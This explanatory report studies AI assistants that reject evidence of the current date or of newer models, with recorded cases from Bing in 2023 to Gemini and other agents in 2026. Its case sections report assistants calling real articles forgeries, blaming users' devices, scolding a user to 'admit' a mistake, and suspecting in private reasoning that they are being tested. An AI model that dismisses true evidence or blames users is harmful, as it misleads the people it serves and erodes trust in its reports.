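# When AI assistants with web search reject evidence of the current year or of their own release

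## How an assistant comes to hold a date and a version for itself

In early 2026, a user asked Google's assistant Gemini 3 Pro who leads the United States Department of War. The model searched the web and named the right person, but wrote in its reasoning that the news reports it had found, which were dated 2026, looked like "alternate reality or satire". The essay *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* records this exchange and several like it, and describes this as the model's most common error.

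Assistants such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from what came before. Most can now search the web, but some have still told users that the current year has not arrived, beginning with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, and some have mistaken news of newer AI models for fiction or part of a test. These cases concern how a model weighs what it already holds about itself and the date against what someone shows it. In this report, "self-belief" means whatever a model says or assumes about its own version, abilities or place in time. Applying this term, or "believe" and "doubt", to a model does not imply that it has experiences.

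### Training and the training cutoff

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up facts and grammar. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and rewarding the kinds of answer they want. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After release, the weights change only when the developer issues an update, not when a user types something.

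A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, has a cutoff of January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* The two models were therefore about ten and five months behind, respectively, at release. The time since cutoff, measured to the moment someone uses the model, keeps growing for as long as the model is in use.

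A single date makes the cutoff look sharper than it is. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, put 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events to a range of models, roughly seven for each week from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for the dates at which the scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its developer, Anthropic, declares a cutoff of January 2025, which fits the last drop and hides the earlier one. The researchers suspect that such partial cutoffs correspond to different phases of training. They also asked each model for its cutoff, and the replies were often too early:

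| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Drops that Pęzik and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
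| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model that infers the current date from its own estimate of its training cutoff can start from a date that is a year or more too early. Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the training data cutoff. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that verify citations, adopts this distinction for Claude. Its results suggest that the gap between what was in a model's training data and what the model can reliably recall matters as much as the cutoff.

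The programmer Simon Willison describes a case where that gap may have mattered. Anthropic's instructions to Claude 4.6 included a sentence saying that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, because without it the model would deny that he was president. Willison attributes the denial to the training cutoff and to what the model had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. But according to Anthropic, the training data for that generation ends in August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. The data very probably included reports of the inauguration, and older text about his 2020 claim seems to have outweighed them.

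### Why a model has no clock

Unless the text given to a model includes the date, the model's only clues to the date are in its weights. Chat applications insert the date out of sight, so users rarely notice this, as tianpan.co (2026) explains to developers. Software that reaches the model through an API, the channel by which one program sends requests to another, has to supply the date itself. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (2025) found that Gemini's web application gave the correct date, while the API did so only when the request contained it. When asked where it got the date, the model cited the "Current information" in the request.

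With no date in front of it, a model will still usually name a year when asked, and that year comes largely from post-training. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, worked with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data outsiders can inspect. Before post-training, ten differently worded prompts for the current year drew scattered answers, averaging somewhere between 2011 and 2016. After the first step of post-training they all drew 2023, the commonest year in the post-training examples. The researchers then repeated that step with 200 added to every four-digit number in the examples, and the model gave the year as 2223. (A model's choice of verb tense also implies a year, which need not be the year it states.)

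### Where a date or a version can come from

A model first learns a date and a version for itself from its training text and post-training examples. During a conversation, the system prompt, the user or search results can also supply a date or a version name.

The system prompt is text that the operator, the company or developer running the service, places before the conversation. Anthropic uses one in its web, desktop and mobile applications, but not in its API. It publishes a version used in some chats with web search turned off; chats with search turned on use other, unpublished versions, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The text for Claude Opus 4.7 dated 9 November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), tells the model its name, describes it as belonging to an earlier generation, lists four newer models, and puts its reliable knowledge cutoff at the end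 of January 2026. It also has a slot for the current date and time, and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would when talking to someone from that later date. The model should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff that it cannot verify without search.

The model cannot reopen its training documents or see when they were written, so what it holds from training comes without a source. A system prompt usually deserves trust because the operator knows the date and the product, but the model cannot tell from the text alone whether it is accurate. An operator can write any year there, as van Adrichem and colleagues did in their experiments. Users can also type anything, and some of them are joking. Search results are the only source the model can check, since it can send another query and see whether separate outlets agree, although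 every page it compares comes through the same tool.

### Why a model's own release is missing from its training text

A developer collects text and trains a model on it before announcing the product, so the announcement, press coverage and users' comments come after the pre-training text is complete. Fable 5's training data end in January 2026, and the model was released in June. A leak or product plan might put a future model's name into the text, but an account of the release almost never gets in. The text does contain a lot about the model's predecessors.

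A model can therefore learn its version only in post-training or from the conversation. If neither supplies it, the model tends to guess. On a Google developer forum, ihssmaheel reported in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* that Claude Opus gave the wrong name inside Antigravity, a Google coding environment. The reply was that models often guess their identity from training data unless someone writes the version into the system instruction. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found the same weakness by asking other companies' models, through the API, which version of Claude they were. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest became markedly confused about its identity, and Google's gemini-2.0-flash did little better. The web versions of the models in the paper's main studies all appear to have system instructions that identify them.

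Post-training can teach a model a permanent name, but it cannot permanently establish that the model is the newest. The system prompt of 1 September 2026 in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) introduced that model as the newest in its family. Opus 4.7's prompt still listed Fable 5.1 among the latest models on 30 October, but by 9 November Anthropic had replaced it there with Fable 5.2. A model that learned in training that it was the latest would have been wrong within weeks, and only text from outside could correct it. The prompt of 24 July 2026 in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) makes this dependence explicit, saying that the release of Fable 5 and a brief suspension of access to it fall after the training cutoff, "so Claude knows about them only from this notice".

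Even earlier replies in the same conversation can mislead an assistant about its version or training cutoff. Anthropic warns in its prompts that a user may switch models partway through, so replies that name a different model or cutoff may have been accurate for the model that wrote them.

### One search, step by step

A search tool lets a model query the web and read the results during a conversation. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes the process. The model reads the user's message and judges whether the answer depends on anything current; for settled facts, it answers from memory. If it decides to search, it writes a query, such as "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the query and return a list of results, each with the page's address, title, content and date of last update. The model reads these, then searches again or writes its answer with citations. A question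 about a single fact typically takes one to three searches.

No step in this sequence establishes whether the search results are true. The model receives them as more text, alongside the user's message and the system prompt, and when they contradict what it learned in training, it has to rely on one or the other.

Many assistants also write out their reasoning before the answer. Users often see only a summary of it, but it can show the order of the steps. In a forum thread begun by Puneet_Sai (2025), *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, another participant posted such a summary after asking Gemini 2.5 Flash about the 2025 Super Bowl. The model first established the date, concluded that the game was over, chose its search terms, and then found the Philadelphia Eagles' 40–22 win. Puneet_Sai had been asking the same question and getting the reply that it was May 2024 and the game had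 not happened yet. He suspected that the search sometimes failed to start, though Google's staff could not reproduce the fault. A wrong date could by itself prevent the search, because a model that takes the year to be 2024 has no reason to look up the result of a game in 2025.

An outdated belief about the year can also get into an assistant's search queries. A query confined to 2024 returns pages from 2024, which then seem to confirm that the year is 2024. In 2025 users noticed Anthropic's coding assistant adding "2024" to its web searches, and *Fix Claude Code adding 2024 to web searches* (2025) shares a small program that corrects the year before the query is sent. *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters*, from the developers of the chat interface chat-ui, traces a similar fault to the developers' own instructions. They had told models to use the actual year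 for past events, "not today's year", and models treated this as a ban on the current year and filled the search tool's date range with old dates from training. The developers rewrote the instruction and added the date in a format that the model could copy straight into the tool.

Training can change this habit. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports on agents that search for legal material, where the law in force depends on the date. Untrained agents leaned towards the period around their training cutoff and wrote between 97 and 227 queries with an explicit time reference. An agent with the same underlying model and system prompt wrote 502 after training. The training rewarded correct final answers, and nobody had told the agent how to phrase a query.

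### Four kinds of response

Reports of assistants "getting the year wrong" mix together four different things.

- An outdated answer given without looking. Gemini 2.5 Flash had Google search available and told Chakrabarti_P, in *Gemini-2.5-flash is not returning latest results*, that the current president was Joe Biden.
- An arithmetic slip about dates. A developer in the forum thread *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date* gave several Gemini models a list of dates, and they got many of the weekdays wrong.
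- A dismissal, in which the model has the evidence and sets it aside as false, forged, hypothetical or part of a test. In November 2025 Gemini 3, with search off, told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the real Wikipedia entries he showed it were machine-made, by his account in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025).
- Acceptance with private doubt. Gemini 3 Pro, asked which language models were at the frontier, described the real models in its search results as "fictional projections" in its reasoning text, in another exchange from *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*.

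This report is about dismissal and private doubt, because only these involve a model weighing evidence against what it already holds. An outdated answer may look the same to a user. In May 2025 the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results gave the right day and month but said the year was 2024, which Android Authority (2025) confirmed by trying it, but nobody had shown the system evidence that it then rejected. Classifying a case requires knowing whether search was on, whether it ran, and what text it returned. Identifying private doubt also requires the reasoning text, since the visible answer may be correct, as it was in the Department of War case. When a company shows only a summary of that text, or none of it, users will miss some of these cases, so the public record probably overrepresents assistants whose reasoning is easy to view.

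## Recorded cases, from Bing in 2023 to Gemini in 2026

### Bing, February 2023

The earliest widely shared case comes from the first days of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could run web searches and summarise the results. On 12 February 2023, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked it where *Avatar* was showing. Bing took this to mean the 2009 film, so the user named the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened two months earlier. Bing replied that the sequel was not out yet. It gave the current date correctly but placed it before the release date, in a reply quoted in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023): "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022."

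The user objected that 2022 could not be in the future if it was now 2023. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces much of what followed. The chatbot agreed with the objection, but then wrote that the date was really 12 February 2022 and that the user would have to wait about ten months for the film. From then on it insisted that the year was 2022. When the user said that a phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone was malfunctioning, had the wrong settings or had a virus. It offered to show evidence that the year was 2022, though none appears in the published extracts. After several more messages, it told the user to admit the mistake, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

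It is unclear whether Bing searched the web during this exchange. Users had extracted what appeared to be its instructions, which required it to search whenever someone wanted information, with up to three searches per reply. According to the same text, its internal knowledge ended in 2021. Willison notes that several people obtained essentially the same document by different methods, which makes it unlikely that the chatbot invented it. But a planned release date could have come from training text or an old web page, and both would have described the film as forthcoming.

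The evidence for the exchange is a set of screenshots from one user. Willison considered whether they were a prank and decided they were probably genuine, because they resembled other strange Bing conversations from the same week and the user's comment history looked ordinary. When Pringle showed the replies to Microsoft, a spokesperson did not dispute them and said the company expected mistakes during the preview.

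Bing had only the user's word to go on, including the user's report of what the phone displayed. Unlike in most later cases, Bing had itself given the correct date before rejecting it. It changed the date to support its earlier answer about a film.

### Gemini 2.5, April 2025

Two years later, a Gemini 2.5 user posted a similar argument on Google's developer forum, this time with the model's reasoning text. In the thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), the user was getting help with a script whose output had timestamps from April 2025. The reasoning text described these dates as "far in the future" and attributed them to a faulty clock on the user's machine.

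The user asked what day the model thought it was. It apologised, but only for the word "far": April 2025 was just a year away, it wrote, since the present was April 2024. The user then stated that the date was 3 April 2025. In its reasoning the model compared this with its "internal knowledge", found that the year did not match, and listed possible explanations:

- a typing error by the user, which it rated the most likely;
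- a user who sincerely thought it was 2025, which it rated less likely;
- a test of whether it knew the date;
- a computer clock set to the wrong year.

The list left out the possibility that the model's information was old. The model's visible answer gave the date as 3 April 2024 "according to my internal system clock and calendar data" and again suggested that the computer's clock was ahead. As another participant pointed out, a language model has no such clock. The model probably took the day and month from the user's message and changed only the year.

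Other people in the thread described the same fault. One had been using PowerShell, a Microsoft scripting tool, to fix a problem with a company network. The assistant kept attributing the problem to a wrong system date, and he looked for the cause before realising that the assistant had the date wrong. Another shared a picture from a security camera, and Gemini told him that the year on it was wrong. By his account, he played along and eventually convinced the model that he was sending it information from the future. It then accepted what he showed it but continued to treat April 2024 as its own present.

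Search was probably off in the original exchange, although the user did not say so. One participant found that Gemini's web application gave the right date, while the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, gave a date in May 2024. Another explained that models in AI Studio have no tools unless the user switches them on. A third disagreed, saying that the AI Studio version had given the right date a few days earlier and that something had since broken. Nobody from Google settled the matter in the thread. The record is text that users pasted in, without logs, but several people reported the problem separately.

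### AI Overviews, May 2025

The error in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, became known when a Reddit user searched for "Is it 2025?" in late May 2025. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025) found that searching "What year is it?" produced a plain box with the correct year instead of an overview, so whether Google gave the right answer could depend on how the question was phrased.

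The answers also varied between users. Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) collected examples on 29 May, a Thursday. One overview stated both that it was 2025 and that it was not. Another gave the date as 28 May 2024 and cited "a calendar". A third gave the right date but the wrong weekday, with a supporting link that led to Google's home page.

Google told Android Authority that it was working on an update, and by 30 May the overview gave the correct year. TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that at first the answer was right only most of the time. The overview's wording, "according to the provided information", made the reporter suspect that Google had patched that one question by hand. Futurism noted that Google did not explain what had caused the error.

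This case is among the best documented because several outlets observed the fault directly. But it is weak evidence that the system rejected correct information, since no published example shows an overview disregarding a page with the right year. The contradictory answers on the same day seem more likely to come from a system with no fixed date than from one that consistently rejected evidence against 2024.

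### Gemini 3 and Andrej Karpathy, November 2025

The best-known case is also the easiest to misremember. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its public release. He told it that the year was 2025, and it did not accept this. His own account, quoted at length in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, makes the order of events clear.

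Karpathy first gave the model articles and images from 2025. It replied that they were fake and that he was using generative AI to trick it. It listed "dead giveaways" that a machine had written real Wikipedia entries. He also gave it results from Google Image Search, and it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation. He later realised that he had not turned on the model's Google Search tool. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he was right.

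Karpathy had therefore supplied the search results that Gemini 3 called forgeries, and the model changed its answer because of a search it ran itself. BusinessGhana's reprint of TechCrunch's report lists "Google search results" among the things he showed the model, and Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions "Google search screenshots". Both articles later explain that the search tool was off, but a reader who misses that sentence could wrongly conclude that Gemini 3 searched the web and dismissed what it found.

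Once search was on, the model checked several of the headlines that Karpathy had already shown it, including, according to BusinessGhana, Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet and the delay of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It then found other news itself, including Nvidia's market value of $4.54 trillion, and apologised for "gaslighting" him. The same headlines had failed to persuade it when he supplied them, so their content cannot have made the difference. The material now reached the model through the search tool, which may also have added other text, such as extra instructions or a date. Karpathy does not say whether it did.

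He suspected, though, that he had an earlier version of the model with "a stale system prompt". If that prompt stated an old date, the user's claim conflicted with the operator's, and relying on the operator's date is a more defensible mistake than relying on old training data. If the prompt gave no date, the model had only its training to go on. Nobody outside Google can now check whether the prompt gave a date.

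In the screenshot that The Hans India quotes, the model wrote that its pre-training data "clearly ended in 2024" and that this had convinced it that it was in the past. That date is close to the cutoff Google states, but the model was probably inferring the cause of its mistake from the conversation.

Karpathy is a credible witness with no obvious reason to invent the story, and he posted screenshots. But the full transcript is not public, and he did not respond when TechCrunch asked for further comment. The many news articles about the exchange all rely on his posts, so they count as one case.

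### Two kinds of error in January 2026

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked several free chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that the confusion came from sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, wrote that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's model got the news right.

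These replies closely resemble the dismissals of 2025, including the theory about why the user was mistaken. But the only evidence the two services are known to have had was the question's premise. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a follow-up by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. On 5 January its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the system had been inconsistent about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson gave Wired a different explanation, saying that the service had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and might have spent less computing effort on it.

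ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected a user's report of an invasion, probably without looking anything up. The unsupported report was weak evidence and deserved some doubt, but they were wrong to deny it outright when a search would have settled the question. The event was also only hours old, unlike cases in which a model has missed a whole year.

Later that month several assistants stumbled on a question about the calendar, "is 2027 next year?" Futurism (2026) tried it on four systems:

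- AI Overviews answered no. It gave the current year as 2026, put 2027 two years away, and named 2028 as next year.
- ChatGPT, running the free version of GPT-5.2, also began with no, then corrected itself in the same reply.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same, after correctly stating that the date was Thursday, 15 January 2026.
- Gemini 3 got it right.

In the first three cases, the model had the right year in front of it, or at least wrote it down. It didn't dispute any evidence, but either miscounted one year forward or answered "no" before working out the answer. A user who saw only the first word of the reply might easily have concluded that the model thought it was an earlier year, but the cause was closer to that of Bing's first mistake about the film.

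Mint's *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts* describes a different version of the error, in which an overview gave an outdated year, 2025, as the current one. Google's AI Mode, a separate search feature that ran on Gemini 3, did not make this mistake. The article also says that AI Overviews had earlier called the game *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* fake. This is closer to dismissing evidence, because the game was real, but the article does not describe what the overview had retrieved before it answered.

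### Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning text, February 2026

The clearest record of a model doubting its own live search results is Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published on 12 February 2026. Kaufman was using Gemini 3 Pro with search working, and he quotes its reasoning text for four questions. At least one passage of the reasoning text shows that the prompt stated the current date.

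The first was about the leader of the Department of War. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. In the reasoning text, the "red flags" were the search results' 2026 dates and their references to a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. One of the results came from a US military website. Trump and Vance had won the election in November 2024, before this model's stated cutoff, so part of what the model treated as unreal could have been in its training data, although coverage of the last months before a cutoff is often thin.

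Kaufman next asked which language models were at the frontier. The search results mentioned Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, a version of which he was using at work. The reasoning text described both as "future" models and treated their appearance as part of a trend of hypothetical scenarios. It then discussed how such references might affect his expectations about AI progress, which he had not asked about.

His third question was about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. In its reasoning text, the model described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and as reflecting a counterfactual world in which Trump had won, Vance was vice president and Kirk had been assassinated in 2025. It inferred that someone was testing how it handled invented future events, and wrote that the prompt's date of 12 February 2026 "further supports this interpretation".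 It then decided to answer from the results as though they described current reality, and to add a disclaimer only if needed.

The last question was about the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model considered several explanations for the date, including a wrong system clock, a request for predictions, a fictional setting, and "a future model with future data", which was close to the truth. It instead assumed that the user wanted a forecast written as if it were current news, and planned to state what had happened and then list scheduled events where useful.

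Kaufman judged that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent much time and text on imagined scenarios. He prints only one of the visible answers, so readers have to rely on his judgment for the rest. Even if the answer in the final example turned out well, the plan behind it carries some risk, because a model that treats its answer as a forecast has less reason to separate what its sources report from its own predictions.

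In Kaufman's case, Gemini 3 ran its own search and still treated the results as fiction, a behavior people sometimes attribute to the model in Karpathy's case. The doubt appeared only in the reasoning text, and the model went along with the results in its answers. In the passages Kaufman quotes, it never dropped the idea that the setting might be artificial. Karpathy's model, by contrast, rejected the evidence openly and reversed itself after one search.

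The question about the Department of War was the first that Kaufman thought to try when he sat down to write, so he probably did not search through hundreds of normal conversations to find an odd one. But he does not say how many other questions he tried, and he quotes only excerpts.

A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, describes a related problem in a coding tool. A user was converting a website to a simpler text format when Gemini offered to add links supporting some statements about a war. None of the links worked, because the model had made them up. It then explained why it took 2026 to be in the future. Gemini's ordinary web application gave the same user several current, working links. The user guessed that Google had tuned the coding model differently, but the coding tool may not have searched. The post does not confirm either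 explanation. Gemini was wrong about the year and invented references, but there is no clear evidence that it dismissed anything it had read.

### The second half of 2026

Few cases from the second half of 2026 are well documented. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes one from 29 August at Workloft Labs, a small company that uses AI models to sort the morning's news. A cheap model had picked out a story about Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate laboratory and factory equipment. According to the summary, an agent had cut the time to re-lock a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6. A second AI agent, assigned to assess the selected stories, judged that the first model had probably invented this one.

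The release was real. Anthropic had announced it two days earlier, and opening the company's page was enough to correct the verdict. Churchill reports that a panel of AI judges at the same firm had previously unanimously rejected a genuine research finding because its dates looked like science fiction. The firm sells AI services, doesn't name either model, and provides no evidence beyond its own account.

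The August agent's mistake was also more understandable than Gemini 3's treatment of real Wikipedia entries. It had a summary by another language model, and such summaries sometimes contain invented details, so suspicion was reasonable until someone opened the source. But the agent was wrong to present its suspicion as a confident verdict, based partly on the story not sounding like Anthropic.

Amanda Caswell tested how out of date ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were for Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, published on 17 September 2026, and found that web search had not solved the problem. For someone who only wants the name of the latest model, a stale answer is as wrong as a denial. But an assistant that has not found the announcement may accept it once it does, whereas Gemini 3 Pro already had pages about GPT-5.2 and called them fictional projections.

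None of the published excerpts shows the most direct case, in which an assistant with search enabled reads about its own release and rejects it. The nearest example is Gemini's treatment of rival companies' models. The recorded cases also lack a well-sourced example of a coding assistant changing a newer model's name to an older one. A programmer can correct that error without reporting it, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that the error is rare.

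### The cases compared

| Case | Search | Evidence in front of the model | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Available; unclear whether it ran | User's word and phone date | Blamed the phone and the user | Held to 2022 |
| Gemini 2.5, April 2025 | Probably off | Timestamps and user's word | Blamed a typing error or the computer's clock | Held to 2024 |
| AI Overviews, May 2025 | Part of the product | Unknown | Gave a wrong or contradictory year | Google corrected it, unevenly at first |
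| Gemini 3 (Karpathy), November 2025 | Off, then on | Articles, images and image-search results | Called them AI forgeries | Accepted 2025 after its own search |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity on Maduro, January 2026 | Available; probably unused | Premise of the question | Blamed misinformation | ChatGPT correct two days later |
| "Is 2027 next year?", January 2026 | Unclear | Nothing in dispute | Mostly miscounted | ChatGPT and Claude corrected themselves |
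| Gemini 3 Pro (Kaufman), February 2026 | On | Live search results and, at least once, a stated date | Suspected fiction or a test in its reasoning | Mostly reasonable answers |
| Workloft's agent, August 2026 | Source not opened at first | Another model's summary | Called a real release invented | Corrected after opening the source |

People posted most of these exchanges because they were strange or funny, and had no such reason to post conversations in which the assistant read the date and got on with the task. The cases show that dismissal happens and what forms it takes, but not how often it happens, since nobody counted the ordinary conversations. They also can't be used to rank the companies. Gemini's frequent appearance may reflect a real weakness in Google's models, but it may also reflect that users could open its reasoning text and that one famous exchange in November 2025 prompted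 others to look for more. Few cases date from late 2026, which may mean that the models improved or that people stopped finding the error worth posting.

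## The view that outdated knowledge and missing tools explain the cases

Karpathy said he and Gemini 3 argued because the model's training data contained nothing from 2025 and he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Most press reports repeated this explanation, including Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* and the TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reprinted.

Outdated knowledge and the lack of a search tool can explain Gemini 3's behavior, so no special trait in the model is needed. Without search, a language model can check a claim only against what it learned in training and the text in its context. Gemini 3 had learned from many years of text about the world up to 2024. The evidence for a later date was one user's word and some files from the same user. The model could not look for a second source, and real headlines from November 2025 would have been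 as new to it as invented ones. Once it had settled on 2024, forgery was one of the few explanations left for the headlines. This account also fits how the dispute ended, since the model gave in after running its own search.

Gemini 3 Pro's training cutoff seems not to fit this view. Google puts it at January 2025, so the model had probably seen some text written in 2025, yet it kept giving the year as 2024. Defenders of the view answer that a model's estimate of its own cutoff can easily be too early.

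### Thin coverage of the last months

People keep writing about a month's events for years. An election appears in that week's news, then in analysis, court cases, encyclopedia articles and memoirs. A developer collecting training text therefore gets nearly all of this writing for older months, but only the earliest part of it for recent ones.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that people write 100 pages about each month's events during that month and 20 more each month after that, and that a developer collects all the pages written through December 2025.

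| Month of the events | Pages collected (invented) |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 100 + 24 × 20 = 580 |
| December 2024 | 100 + 12 × 20 = 340 |
| February 2025 | 100 + 10 × 20 = 300 |
| June 2025 | 100 + 6 × 20 = 220 |
| December 2025 | 100 |

If the model needs about 300 pages to recall a month's events reliably, its reliable knowledge ends in February 2025, ten months before the true cutoff. A model that treated February 2025 as the present would already be ten months behind when the developer finished collecting training data.

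Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes the same pattern in the company's own models, whose knowledge is "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche". According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text up to July 2025 but considers its knowledge most reliable up to January 2025. The spring 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the two dates as five months apart for two models, but as January 2026 for the newest one. Anthropic may have found a way to improve the model's knowledge of the last months of its training data, or it may have changed how it judges reliability.

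New collections of training data also contain old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They measured how well various open models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. One model, RedPajama, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 but was best at predicting versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data dated from before 2023. Fresh web crawls contained many old copies, and the software for removing duplicates missed those that differed slightly. Developers can counteract this bias towards older text by giving newer copies more weight. Models trained on the Pile matched their stated date, March 2020, because its compilers had given that month's copy of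 Wikipedia triple weight.

This work is now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and better methods exist. Cheng and colleagues' method misestimated when the training data actually ended by an average of 2.71 years across 13 models, compared with 0.85 years for the later method of van Adrichem and colleagues. But the later work supports the underlying point: although OLMo 2's pre-training text ran to 2023, the most common year in it was 2008 or 2010, depending on the stage.

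A model may also have newer knowledge that it doesn't use. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, built about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. LLaMa2, with a cutoff of September 2022, gave answers that fitted 2019 best. The researchers then trained it on the correct 2022 answers to questions that it already had some chance of getting right. Its score on other questions, marked by 2022's answers, rose by up to 62%. Some of the knowledge that seemed missing was already in the model, so a lack of text from the present doesn't always fully explain even a model's first guess.

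### Estimating a cutoff from outside

The companies behind Claude and GPT do not release their training data, so outsiders have to infer a model's effective cutoff from its answers. In September 2026 an analyst did this with quizzes drawn from Wikipedia's chronologies of daily events. Each question asked what had happened on a given day and offered eight answers. A model that guesses gets about one in eight right, so its knowledge of events effectively ends where its accuracy falls to that level.

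Knowledge of events dropped off at about the end of December 2025 in all Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards, which suggests that Anthropic built them on a single pre-training run. In the GPT-5.6 models, it lasted until about late February 2026. Although Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5's cutoff as May 2026, the model showed no more knowledge of recent events than earlier models with a cutoff of January 2026. Questions about software package versions gave the same result. The method has limits. Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, made so many errors on every period that its results showed no clear drop, so its knowledge seemed to extend into the future. The conclusions about training runs are outsiders' guesses.

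The analyst also asked each model for today's date. The answers followed the models' knowledge fairly closely, which fits the missing-knowledge view. But four models gave different dates even though the quizzes had found that they had the same effective cutoff. Sonnet 5 gave a later date than Opus 4.7, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 gave later dates still. Something besides knowledge of events, probably post-training, must have affected the dates.

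Models also gave outdated answers about their own identity. When nothing in the conversation told them their names, older Claude models tended to call themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's models called themselves GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and more recently GPT-5 or just "ChatGPT". Claude Sonnet 5 regularly said it was OpenAI's GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that the training text included users' conversations with older assistants. A model's belief about its version can therefore be out of date for much the same reason as its knowledge of the news.

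### Does disbelief grow with time since cutoff?

If text missing from the training data causes the disbelief, the disbelief should become more common as the time since cutoff grows. A month after its cutoff, a model encounters little that differs from its training data, but two years later it may encounter a different government, unfamiliar products and several generations of newer AI models.

The recorded cases fit this loosely. Gemini 3 was about ten months past its cutoff when it argued with Karpathy, and Bing's internal knowledge ended more than a year before the *Avatar* dispute. The effective cutoff explains the Gemini 2.5 case of April 2025 much better than the official one. The official cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model of the same family, was only three months earlier, but the drops that Pęzik and colleagues found for Flash fall in the first half of 2024, which is also where the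 model in the forum thread placed itself.

These cases differ in model, prompt and access to search, so they can't show whether disbelief grows or how fast. Fact-checking experiments come closer to showing this, but their results conflict. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70% of claims from before 2024 correctly and only 49% of later ones. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the same model scored 73% before its cutoff and 80% after it, and GPT-3.5 rose from 66% to 80%. The second paper suggests this is because companies keep adjusting closed models with human feedback after the cutoff.

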